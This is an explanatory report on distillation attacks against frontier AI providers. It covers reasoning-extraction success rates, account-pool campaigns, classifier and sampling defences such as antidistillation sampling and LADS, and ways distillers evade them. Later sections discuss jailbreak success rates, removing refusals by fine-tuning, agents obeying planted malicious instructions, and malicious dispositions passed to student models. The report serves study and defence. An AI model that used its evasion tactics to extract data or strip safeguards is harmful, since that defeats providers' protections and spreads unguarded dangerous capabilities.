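OpenAI tested its defences with six AI models that acted as attackers. When the attackers tried to extract reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) gives their average success rate as 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, success fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to a brief report by the Chinese news site DoNews.

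These percentages are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own tests. They don't measure how much reasoning real distillers obtained. At a success rate of 0.2%, a search the size of the one run on Claude, which covered more than 12,000 techniques, would succeed about 24 times.

How much those successes matter depends on why they are rare. If every technique works once in 500 tries, a distiller has to send about 500 requests for each trace. The average success rate would be the same if one technique in 500 worked every time, but a distiller who found that technique would then need only one request per trace.

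### Anthropic's October 2026 results

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced that, on early evidence, its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. In the company's more precise wording, quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. 许 gives the other main figures.

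| Result | What Anthropic counted | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 99% less data | Reasoning tokens extracted by distillers, before and after the new defences | Final answers, summaries and unnoticed campaigns |
| Tens of thousands of bans | Accounts connected with distillation | Replacement accounts |
| Bans in under two hours | Time from the start of an attack, for some accounts | Accounts banned later or never |
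| False-positive rate below 0.1% | Apparently, innocent requests that the extraction classifier blocked | Honest accounts banned by mistake |

The low end of the range in the first row would leave distillers with ten times as many reasoning tokens as the high end. If they had been extracting 100 billion a month, a 90% reduction would leave them 10 billion and a 99% reduction would leave them 1 billion.

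Reducing the reasoning tokens a distiller gets doesn't necessarily reduce what a student model learns by the same amount. The distiller may still get the answer and a summary of the reasoning, which are useful for training. In agentic work, the distiller also sees the commands the model runs and the files it changes.

Anthropic can measure extraction only in traffic it recognises as distillation. Suppose the campaigns it knows about extracted 100 billion reasoning tokens a month before the change and 1 to 10 billion afterwards, a reduction of 90 to 99%. If unnoticed campaigns extracted another 20 billion a month throughout, the total fell from 120 billion to between 21 and 30 billion, a reduction of 75 to 83%. The difference between the measured and actual reductions would be larger if distillers moved from known campaigns to unnoticed ones.

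A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the defences from other changes in distillers' behaviour. Some distillers may have finished collecting the data they needed, and others may have moved to less protected models, as Anthropic warned they could.

Ban speed matters most for heavily used accounts. An account used at Alibaba's peak rate would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, compared with an average of 667 per account in the February figures. Accounts in Moonshot's relay averaged about one request every four hours, so a provider would have to act on a single request to ban one within two hours.

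The classifier that blocks extraction works in two stages. In such classifiers, a first stage that needs little compute usually checks all the traffic, and a slower second stage checks only what the first flagged. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of innocent requests and the second upholds 4% of those mistakes, the combined false-positive rate is 0.08%. Anthropic runs its classifier on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1. 许 writes that the classifier's false-positive rate is close to that of the safeguard that stops Claude from helping to develop biological weapons.

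A provider that handled 100 million innocent requests a day and wrongly blocked just under 0.1% of them would still block nearly 100,000 a day. The people affected would probably include researchers who study how models reason and developers who build tools that analyse long conversations.

### What the defences cost customers and Anthropic

Anthropic places tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. On 24 September 2026, it also resumed charging for requests that a safeguard blocks, if that safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

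Charging for blocked requests makes it more expensive to search for a technique that works. If blocked requests are free, a distiller pays only for the successful ones. If every request costs c and a share p of them succeeds, each success costs c/p. At 5 cents a request and one success in 500, that is $25 per trace, about half the cost of the programmer's hour in the earlier example. The effect disappears once the distiller finds a reliable technique.

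Honest customers also pay for blocked requests. If up to 0.1% of requests are wrongly blocked, a company that sends 100,000 a month would have up to 100 blocked and, at 5 cents each, would pay up to $5 for them. A block that stops a long task halfway through could cost the company more than that. Preserved thinking also requires some developers to change their software, since programs that shorten or rewrite old messages may no longer work as before.

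Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens. At the earlier examples' price of $25 per million output tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $25 million. The real loss per trillion was probably smaller, because providers charge less for input tokens and agents send a lot of input. Still, as Anthropic acknowledges, the lost revenue gives a provider a financial reason to ignore distillation.

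### Paraphrases, errors and shorter answers

Even if a provider hides every trace, the answers remain useful for training. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested several simple ways to change them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model from the same family. Jiang applied each defence to the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts, trained the student on the result and compared it with a student trained on unchanged answers.

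Jiang tried nine configurations:

- paraphrasing the answers, at three strengths
- replacing 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones
- cutting off answers after 512 or 1,024 tokens
- removing the reasoning and returning only the final result.

Jiang tested each student on mathematics, programming and conversation, which gave 27 results. In 26 of them, the student scored between 93% and 103% of its score without a defence. The strongest paraphrase raised the mathematics score from 67.8% to 69.4%. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but the programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%. That rise amounts to only four of the 164 problems, so it is probably noise.

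Removing the reasoning was the only change that had a large effect, reducing the mathematics score from 67.8% to 31.4%. Programming performance did not decline, probably because a finished program already contains most of the steps a student needs to imitate. This is a serious limitation, since programming is one of the skills distillers most want.

Jiang had switched off the teacher model's separate thinking mode, so the defence deleted the worked solution that a customer would normally read, rather than a hidden trace. A customer who asked for help with algebra would get the answer without an explanation. Few providers could withhold explanations from every customer.

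A distiller could still use those bare results as an answer key, by having its own model attempt each problem many times and training it on the attempts that reach the teacher's result. Jiang's attacker only asked each question once and trained on every answer, including the wrong ones. Jiang points out that a defence that fails against this attacker will also fail against a more capable one. But success against this attacker doesn't guarantee success against a better one, so the large effect on mathematics might not hold up.

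*DistillGuard* may also understate how well the other defences work, because the student was already capable before training and a defence can only remove what the teacher adds. Suppose the student had scored 65% in mathematics before training and 67.8% afterwards. A defence that removed the whole gain would still leave it with 96% of its undefended score, which would look like a failure by Jiang's measure. A weaker student or a stronger teacher would give a clearer test.

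### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Savani and colleagues proposed a more targeted method called antidistillation sampling. It relies on a model usually having several acceptable ways to continue a sentence. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random. The provider shifts these probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student model trained on them.

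To find such tokens, the provider uses a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the distiller's. It first calculates which change to the proxy's parameters would make the proxy worse at a task such as mathematics. Then it makes a tiny change in that direction and checks which tokens the proxy now considers more likely. Training on those tokens pushes a student in the same harmful direction. If p is the teacher's normal probability for a token and Δ is the estimated harm, the new probability is proportional to

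p × e^(λΔ),

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λΔ is 0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. Their new probabilities are about 43% and 57%. If both tokens lead to a correct answer, the customer loses nothing, but the student learns from a worse example.

In practice, the teacher's answers also get worse. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) reports that, in the range of settings studied, the student's accuracy fell by about 40% when the teacher's fell by 20%. Simply making the teacher's choices more random gives a worse trade-off. But a provider whose model became 20% less accurate would quickly lose customers, and a distiller would switch to a rival with better answers.

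The method also depends on the proxy resembling the real student. In these experiments, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a Llama model of about the same size. A frontier laboratory's student would be much larger, and the provider would not know its design.

### How an attacker's resources change the verdict

Libon and colleagues argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without saying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by three things:

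- the query budget, which is the number of requests it can send
- the data budget, which is the number of different questions it has
- the interface, meaning what the API lets it send and see.

Requests are counted separately from questions because repeating a question takes only another API call, while writing a good new one may take skilled work. An attacker with 5,000 questions and 20,000 requests can ask each question four times and keep the best answer. Earlier tests of defences normally assumed that the attacker asked each question only once.

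Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on 5,231 school mathematics problems, using the same models and training procedure as Savani and colleagues. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages. Even with one request per problem, deleting these passages before training raised the student's accuracy well above the originally reported level. Deleting them requires no extra requests and no knowledge of the defence.

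Libon and colleagues also varied the number of requests and whether the attacker could prefill the answer, which means writing its first words and letting the model continue. Some APIs allow prefilling, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The researchers conclude that small changes like these can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works. They also cite Allouah and colleagues, who found that such defences protect much less against a student model that gives more weight to the most instructive answers.

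The query budget matters most for a provider that faces account pools. A pool of thousands of accounts can repeat a question as many times as its operator will pay for. Blocking accounts, raising prices and limiting usage all reduce that budget, so they can make a weak defence of the answers more effective. A published test with one request per question provides little evidence of how a defence would perform against a campaign as large as Alibaba's.

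The same applies to methods that providers already use. According to Libon and colleagues, the leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the API secretly added invented tool definitions to some sessions. A student trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. But after the leak many people knew about this, and a distiller who did could search for the invented tools and delete them.

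### Giving pooled accounts the same random choices

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) introduces LADS, the only method here designed specifically for a distiller with many accounts. LADS leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers that decide which token the model draws.

If 50 people each roll a fair die 200 times, together they normally get 10,000 independent rolls. If everyone instead gets the same sequence of 200 rolls, each person still sees a fair die and cannot notice anything odd, but someone who combines all 50 records has only 200 independent rolls.

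For a language model, the method works as follows:

1. The provider sorts each question into a group, called a bucket, with questions of similar meaning.
2. It counts how many times this account has asked something from that bucket.
3. It combines the bucket and the count with a secret key to produce a seed, the number that determines all the random choices in an answer.
4. The model writes its answer with that seed.

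Two accounts that ask the same question, each for the third time in that bucket, therefore get the same answer. If one account repeats the question, the count rises and the seed changes, so its answers vary as usual. Diao and colleagues call the method lossless because an honest person with one account gets each answer with exactly the same probability as without it.

Their theory starts with a simplified case in which the model produces outputs without being asked a question, and a distiller has K accounts that each collect T outputs. It gives an upper bound on the difference between the student's error on the collected data and its error on new data. This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT) with ordinary sampling, but only 1/√T with coupled random numbers, because extra accounts add no new outputs. With 50 accounts, coupling makes the bound about seven times as large. When users ask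 questions, the effect depends on how many different buckets the distiller's task covers.

Diao and colleagues tested the method on images and text. For images, they spread requests over 50 accounts and trained a student with 31 million parameters on two larger teachers. For text, they trained three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters in mathematics and programming, using a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher. In both settings, the students did worse with coupled random numbers than with ordinary ones.

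### Distillers who divide the questions

LADS reduces the value of a pool only if its accounts ask similar questions. If no two accounts use the same bucket, no two requests share a seed, and the distiller gets the same data it would have got without the defence. A distiller can arrange this by giving each account its own topics, for example by having one account ask all the geometry questions and another all the probability questions.

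A distiller who wants 50 different solutions to one problem can also avoid the coupling by sending the problem 50 times from one account. The answers will be independent because the method deliberately preserves variety within an account. If the distiller instead sends the problem once from each of 50 accounts, and each account is new to the bucket, all 50 answers will be the same.

The provider could respond with broader buckets, such as one for all of mathematics, so that accounts working on different problems share seeds more often. But the same seed leads to different text when the question is different, and an answer to a new problem still teaches a student something new. Broad buckets are therefore harder to avoid than narrow ones, but the answers overlap less.

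Dividing the work by topic makes each account's traffic more uniform, and one account that asks for 50 solutions to the same problem is easier to notice than 50 accounts that each ask once. LADS could therefore push distillers towards behaviour that monitoring individual accounts can detect, although an ordinary user, such as a programmer working on one project all day, also stays on one topic.

Relays and transfer stations would probably avoid most of the coupling without trying, because their questions come from real customers. Two long programming sessions about different projects rarely contain the same request. The method would work best against campaigns that repeatedly send a small set of questions through many accounts.

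Honest organisations with several accounts would get less varied answers. A company that asks the same question through ten keys, to compare the answers or take a majority vote, might get the same answer ten times and mistake the repetition for agreement. The provider could prevent this by counting requests per billing organisation, but that would not help a team whose members signed up separately, and it would also help a distiller's verified shell company.

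### Marking answers for later proof

Providers can also alter answers so that they can prove distillation later, even if the changes don't prevent it. A watermark slightly changes the probabilities of certain tokens according to a secret pattern. No reader would notice the pattern in one answer, but a statistical test can find it in a large amount of text.

Diao and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by Sander and colleagues that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the watermark. Statistical tests can detect these traces even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked. A provider could use such a test to show that a laboratory had trained on the provider's answers. Whether laboratories did so is one of the weaker points in the public evidence about the reported campaigns.

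A positive result would not prove that a laboratory had opened fake accounts, because the laboratory could have collected marked answers from AI-written text that people publish on the web. A distiller could weaken the watermark by rewriting the answers with its own model before training. Most watermarks also change the probabilities of the teacher's answers, which may slightly reduce their quality for everyone.

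### Altered answers for suspects only

A provider can avoid making its model worse for everyone by altering answers only for accounts it suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend doing this subtly. If the provider bans an account, the operator knows the account has been found and replaces it. If the provider leaves the account open and quietly makes its answers less useful, the operator may keep paying for data that harms the model it is training.

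Altered answers are hard to hide from a careful distiller. It can send the same problems through a suspected account and a new one and compare how often each gets them right. For programming and mathematics, it can also run the code or check the result and throw away whatever fails. In *DistillGuard*, even an attacker that kept every wrong answer lost almost nothing in those two subjects when 30% of the answers were wrong.

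Secretly altering answers can harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. A customer whose account is blocked knows it and can appeal, but one who gets altered answers may put faulty code into a product or rely on a wrong calculation, with no reason to blame the provider. Honest customers also check fewer answers than a distiller does, because they bought the model to save themselves the work.

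In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 99,750 honest accounts. If each sent 100 requests a week and the provider put errors into 5% of the answers, honest customers would receive about 500,000 deliberately wrong answers every week. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, they would receive about 5,000.

The harm depends on what the provider changes. Shorter reasoning summaries or less explanation would make the answers less instructive but leave them correct. A method such as LADS would also leave each answer correct. Deliberate errors are much harder to justify, particularly when the customer might be a hospital or a company that runs the model's code automatically.

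A provider could also tell suspected customers that it has restricted their accounts. It could withhold summaries and lower their usage limits until they explain their work or verify their identity. A distiller would learn that it had been noticed, but an honest customer would know that something was wrong and how to fix it.

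## What happens to safeguards in a distilled copy

A distiller who gets past the account checks and collects enough good answers ends up with a student model that has some of the teacher's skills. Whether the student also has the teacher's safeguards depends on where those safeguards are. A provider trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but the classifiers that check requests and answers, and the bans on accounts that misuse the model, operate outside it.

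### Which safeguards can pass to a student

The distiller never receives the provider's classifiers. At most, its logs contain the messages users see when a classifier blocks a request. A student model trained on those messages might learn to refuse, but it would not acquire a separate program that checks its work.

Enforcement depends on the provider's account records and its power to cut off a user's access. A person who downloads the student's weights and runs them on a private machine has no account for the provider to monitor or ban. A laboratory that sells access to its copy can build classifiers and ban customers, but it has to do that work itself, and other companies that host the same weights may not do the same.

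Refusals can pass to a student model because it learns to imitate them like any other text in its training data. The data doesn't need to contain many. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a model substantially safer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the students picked up some of its restraint and produced less toxic text.

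An extraction campaign is unlikely to collect useful refusals by accident. Its questions are mostly about programming and reasoning, which models rarely refuse to answer, and a distiller who cleans the data discards refusals along with other failed answers. If one in 1,000 of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February figures were a refusal, the distillers would have 16,000, far more than Bianchi and colleagues needed. But many would probably be refusals to reveal hidden reasoning, which don't teach a student model to refuse requests about weapons or cyberattacks.

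Training on harmless data can also weaken refusals that the student already had. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained a small chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on a public set of ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests it answered in a clearly harmful way rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. A laboratory that distils into a safety-trained model therefore has to retest that model's refusals, and may have to repeat part of the safety training.

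Even if a laboratory trains a distilled model to refuse harmful requests, anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reduced the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two benchmarks, using one graphics processor and a budget under $200. The same weakness affects every model with public weights, distilled or not.

### How much a student learns from more data

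The smallest student model in Khilar's experiments began with almost no skill in school mathematics, and its gain grew with the number of examples.

| Question-and-answer pairs | Gain in percentage points | Share of the largest gain | Points per 1,000 added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 47% | 7.5 |
| 3,000 | 10.4 | 65% | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 15.9 | 100% | 0.8 |

Cutting the data tenfold, from 10,000 pairs to 1,000, still left 47% of the gain. If another tenfold cut had the same effect, about 22% would remain. So when a provider such as Anthropic reports that it has cut extraction by 90 to 99%, a student model can still keep a much larger share of the gain than of the data.

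However, the 47% is a poor guide to frontier models. It comes from one very small student and one skill, and chance could move each score by three or four points. Alibaba's campaign collected about 15,000 times as many exchanges as the largest set in the table, and no one has published a curve for anything near that size. The curve there might be so flat that losing 90% of the data would hardly matter. But if the most valuable examples are rare, such as long programming sessions that end in success, a tenfold cut would matter a great deal.

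What the student can already do also matters. Khilar separates extraction, which teaches a student a skill it lacks, from elicitation, which draws out a skill it already has. The student that gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900 is an example of elicitation. A larger student, with 1.5 billion parameters, is another example. It did no better on harder mathematics after 4,000 examples than after 1,000. For students like these, a provider that blocked nine requests in ten might not reduce the gain.

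### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, evidence suggested that distillation over an API copied little of a model's ability. Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and reasoning, the models improved little or not at all unless the training data covered the task closely. They had learned to sound confident and well organised, and the raters had mistaken that for ability. Adding more imitation data helped little compared with starting from a better model.

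Reasoning traces changed this. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1 and six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own worked reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

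Very small sets of traces can also work. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Gemini. After training, it solved 15 of that competition's 30 problems, up from 8. A thousand examples are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, so the model must already have known most of what it needed and learned to use that knowledge in longer reasoning. The student models of 2023 knew less to begin with, and the answers they were trained on left out most of the steps.

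A frontier laboratory's own model is already good at programming and mathematics, so much of the gain from training it on a rival's traces probably comes from eliciting abilities it already has. Long agentic tasks may be different, because the model has to learn to plan, use tools and recover from mistakes over hundreds of steps, and ordinary web text contains few examples of that.

### Dangerous skills from harmless data

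If a student model learns to reason better in general, it may get better at subjects the distiller never asked about. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model can help achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or cyber operations, even when the collected exchanges contain little on either subject. It added that distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the reported campaigns had collected.

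A student model has usually been trained on a great deal of biology and computer security before distillation begins, and better reasoning would plausibly help it apply that knowledge. A teacher model's refusals therefore give limited protection. A refusal keeps one dangerous answer out of the training data, but it doesn't keep out the general skill that might let the student work out that answer itself.

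Anthropic's report gives no figures for the claim, though. It doesn't identify the teacher or the student, describe the tests or report how the student scored before training. "Can help achieve" could mean a small improvement on a benchmark or real assistance to an attacker. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to published support. It found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between the open model and an unrestricted frontier model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. The result makes the broader claim more credible but doesn't show how large the effect is in biology or cyber operations.

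OpenAI's comparison of exact traces with summaries is a different case because, according to O'Shei, the training material itself covered coding and defensive security. Zhipu also targeted these skills directly. Before releasing GLM 5.3, it turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges and collected solutions from another American company's model, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. If GLM 5.3 is good at finding flaws, that would be weak evidence about whether such skills arise from unrelated data.

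### Safety tests of the accused laboratories' models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Software agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely, on average, as the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work.

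CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so its test excluded any classifiers on DeepSeek's service. This is the right way to test what someone with the weights could do. But several of the American models were available only through their developers' services, where separate classifiers may have added protection, so the gap between DeepSeek and the American models can't be attributed to trained refusals alone.

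DeepSeek's own tests show how much safeguards outside the model can matter. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of an early GPT-4o. It rated safety much higher when a separate risk-control system checked conversations. People who download R1 don't get that system and have to build their own if they want one.

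CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking dealt mainly with capabilities and political censorship. It found the model heavily censored in Chinese and much less so in English. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) reported that the later model refused significantly fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did.

All these results describe models from laboratories accused of distillation, but they don't show that distillation caused the weakness. An earlier test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania is useful here because it included more American models. In January 2025, the researchers ran an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests and counted how often it worked.

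| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% |
| o1-preview | 26% |

Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1 at refusing requests, though nobody has accused Meta of using fake accounts to copy another model. The four-point difference between the two is only two of the 50 requests. GPT-4o, one of the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled, did not do much better. A developer can evidently build a model with weak refusals without distilling another one.

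### Whether a teacher's dispositions carry over

A student model might inherit traits from its teacher model that aren't visible in the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

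Harmful dispositions spread in the same way. In one test, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The student was also trained only on filtered numbers, yet it gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while control models almost never did.

If cautious dispositions spread like this, a copy of Claude might inherit some of Claude's caution from programming answers alone. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same model, or from very similar ones. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 model did not change the preferences of a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this, which applies only when the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher. In that case, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are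 about.

Qwen, Kimi and GLM have different starting parameters from Claude, so hidden transfer from Claude to any of them is unlikely. They can still learn dispositions that show in the text. For example, if Claude often checks in its traces whether an action might delete a user's files, models trained on those traces can learn to do the same. Hidden transfer is more likely within one laboratory, when it trains a new model on the outputs of an older one with the same base. A fault in one Qwen model could then reach its successors through data that looks harmless.

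### Are distilled models "stripped of safeguards"?

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". In October, it said that such models had in practice lacked proportionally robust safeguards.

The October wording is more accurate, because a distiller adds skills to its own unprotected or partly protected model, which never had the provider's classifiers or account bans. "Stripped out" suggests that the distiller started with a protected model and removed the protection, as a thief with stolen weights might. Whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests depends largely on how much safety training the distiller gives it. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* uses both kinds of wording,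 saying in one place that the original guardrails "do not necessarily transfer" and in another that the extracted capabilities have been stripped of their safety constraints.

Chinese laboratories can restrict their models when they want to. CAISI found political censorship in Kimi that can't have come from Claude, and DeepSeek built its own risk-control system for R1. If these companies' models refuse too few requests about weapons, it is most likely because their developers put less effort into those refusals than Anthropic or OpenAI did.

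Distillation could still contribute, either by weakening existing refusals or by letting a laboratory's capabilities advance faster than its safety work. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of the first effect. Models distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. But R1 refuses relatively little, and long training on reasoning might have weakened the refusals even without a teacher model.

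To separate these explanations, a researcher could train four versions of one base model. Two would learn from a frontier model's answers to a set of questions. The other two would learn from answers that people or the base model wrote to the same questions, filtered so that both pairs reach similar skill. One version from each pair would then get the same safety training. The figures below are invented to show how the result might look.

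| Source of the answers | Harmful requests answered without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 62% | 9% |
| People or the base model | 58% | 8% |

With these figures, distillation would account for one to four points, and the missing safety training for about 50. If the two rows differed greatly even after safety training, distillation would be causing lasting damage. No one has published this comparison for a frontier model. An American laboratory could run it, since it can legally distil its own models and knows exactly what safety training they received.

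### How much of the progress comes from distillation

Anthropic says overseas laboratories have used distillation extensively to keep pace with American companies, and the joint advisory calls it the core of the accused companies' strategy. Others give it a smaller role. *Just Security* quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who calls it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. *Just Security* also says that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being copied, the model and how well the laboratory can use the data.

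Counting tokens doesn't settle the matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February could have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is only 1 to 3% of the text DeepSeek first trained V3 on, but a lot for the later stages of training. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to teach V3 to follow instructions. MiniMax collected more than eight times that many exchanges from Claude, while Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, about a tenth of the number of examples used for V3.

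More data is not always better, because a teacher model's outputs can make a student model worse, as Interconnects points out. The student may imitate a style of reasoning that it can't carry through, or lose habits that worked well for it. Using the data well takes skilled staff and many experiments, so a laboratory that benefits from distillation probably has considerable ability of its own.

*Just Security* puts the average gap between Chinese and American models at about seven months since 2023, although the United States has roughly five times as much advanced computing power. Distillation would help to explain why the gap is so small, and also why it persists, because a distiller can't copy a model before its release. But published research would help to explain the same pattern, because Chinese laboratories can read it and build on it within weeks. A June 2026 report from the Center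 for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, treats distillation as a serious threat but also describes how Chinese developers use smuggled chips and rented foreign hardware to make up for their shortage of computing power. These other factors make it harder to tell how much distillation narrows the gap.

DeepSeek has disputed the charge against it. In the *Nature* paper, it said that V3's training data included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such text in the last stage of V3's initial training. That statement does not cover the later training, where distilled answers would be most useful.

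Anthropic's new defences may provide better evidence of how much distillation matters. If they have cut off most of the reasoning that distillers were getting, laboratories that depended on it should fall further behind over the next few model generations, particularly in agentic programming, which they targeted most. If the gap stays the same, distillation probably mattered less than its critics think. The test will be imperfect because distillers can move to another provider and laboratories can keep using data they have already saved.

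## What unguarded copies mean for capability containment

Capability containment means keeping a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, available only through systems whose safeguards and users the developer controls. It lets a company sell a powerful model before society is ready for everyone to have one like it. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The dangerous capability first appears in a guarded model.
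2. The developer can control who uses that model.
3. Other developers need a long time to match it.
4. The safeguards hold during that time.

Fake accounts most directly undermine a developer's control over who uses its model. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, where Moonshot is based, but it reports that most of the 5,380 accounts in Moonshot's relay appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Extraction also shortens the time a rival needs to match the model, if the extracted answers speed up the rival's training as intended.

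The original model's safeguards may keep working, but the provider's classifiers and account bans don't cover the copy, whose refusals depend on the distiller's own safety training. The capability still appears first in a guarded model, because a distiller can only copy a model that already exists. This would not hold if a laboratory that publishes its weights reached a dangerous capability first.

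A provider that serves a model only through systems it controls can close a gap in a safeguard for every user at once. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, it can delete the files from its own site, but it cannot recall the copies other people have made, and those people can train away the model's refusals.

Other developers can build on the weights too. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese laboratories spread to others through open weights and published techniques. Punishing the original distiller would not stop that spread.

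If the distiller keeps the weights private, it can still monitor users and improve its safeguards. Some control then remains, but the distiller has it instead of the original developer.

### Measuring containment as a delay

Rivals will probably match most capabilities on their own sooner or later, so it makes more sense to measure containment as a delay than to ask whether it holds. The delay runs from the capability's first appearance in a guarded model until people can use an equivalent without comparable safeguards. The fastest route to such an equivalent ends it:

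delay = min(I, D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ),

where I is the time a rival would need without distillation, and Dⱼ is the time it would need with answers from provider j.

Suppose a rival would need 12 months without distillation, 6 months with provider A's answers and 8 months with provider B's.

| Providers that block distillation completely | Delay | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 months | none |
| Only A | 8 months | 2 months |
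| Only B | 6 months | none |
| Both | 12 months | 6 months |

A perfect defence by A alone delays the rival by only two more months, because the rival switches to B. B's defence alone adds no delay. Together, the two defences add six months, more than the sum of their separate effects. No defence against distillation can push the delay past 12 months.

These numbers are invented, and a real laboratory would combine its own research with answers from several providers. To estimate the delay that account defences buy, researchers would need to know:

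- how long the laboratory would take without distilled answers
- how much it slows down when it gets, say, a tenth as many answers
- how quickly it can move to another provider, and how good that provider's model is
- how many useful transcripts it has already saved
- how soon it publishes its weights, and which safeguards it adds first.

The accused laboratories hold most of this information. Outsiders can measure the overall gap between Chinese and American models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy institute SCSP, does this with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

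SCSP cautions that benchmarks alone can't separate the laboratories' own progress from gains due to distillation. The index is also an average, so two models five points apart could be equally good at finding software flaws, or one could be much better.

### Reports of delayed models

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences in autumn 2026, and the first reports of an effect on Chinese laboratories came in late November. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times, Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, in November but then hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

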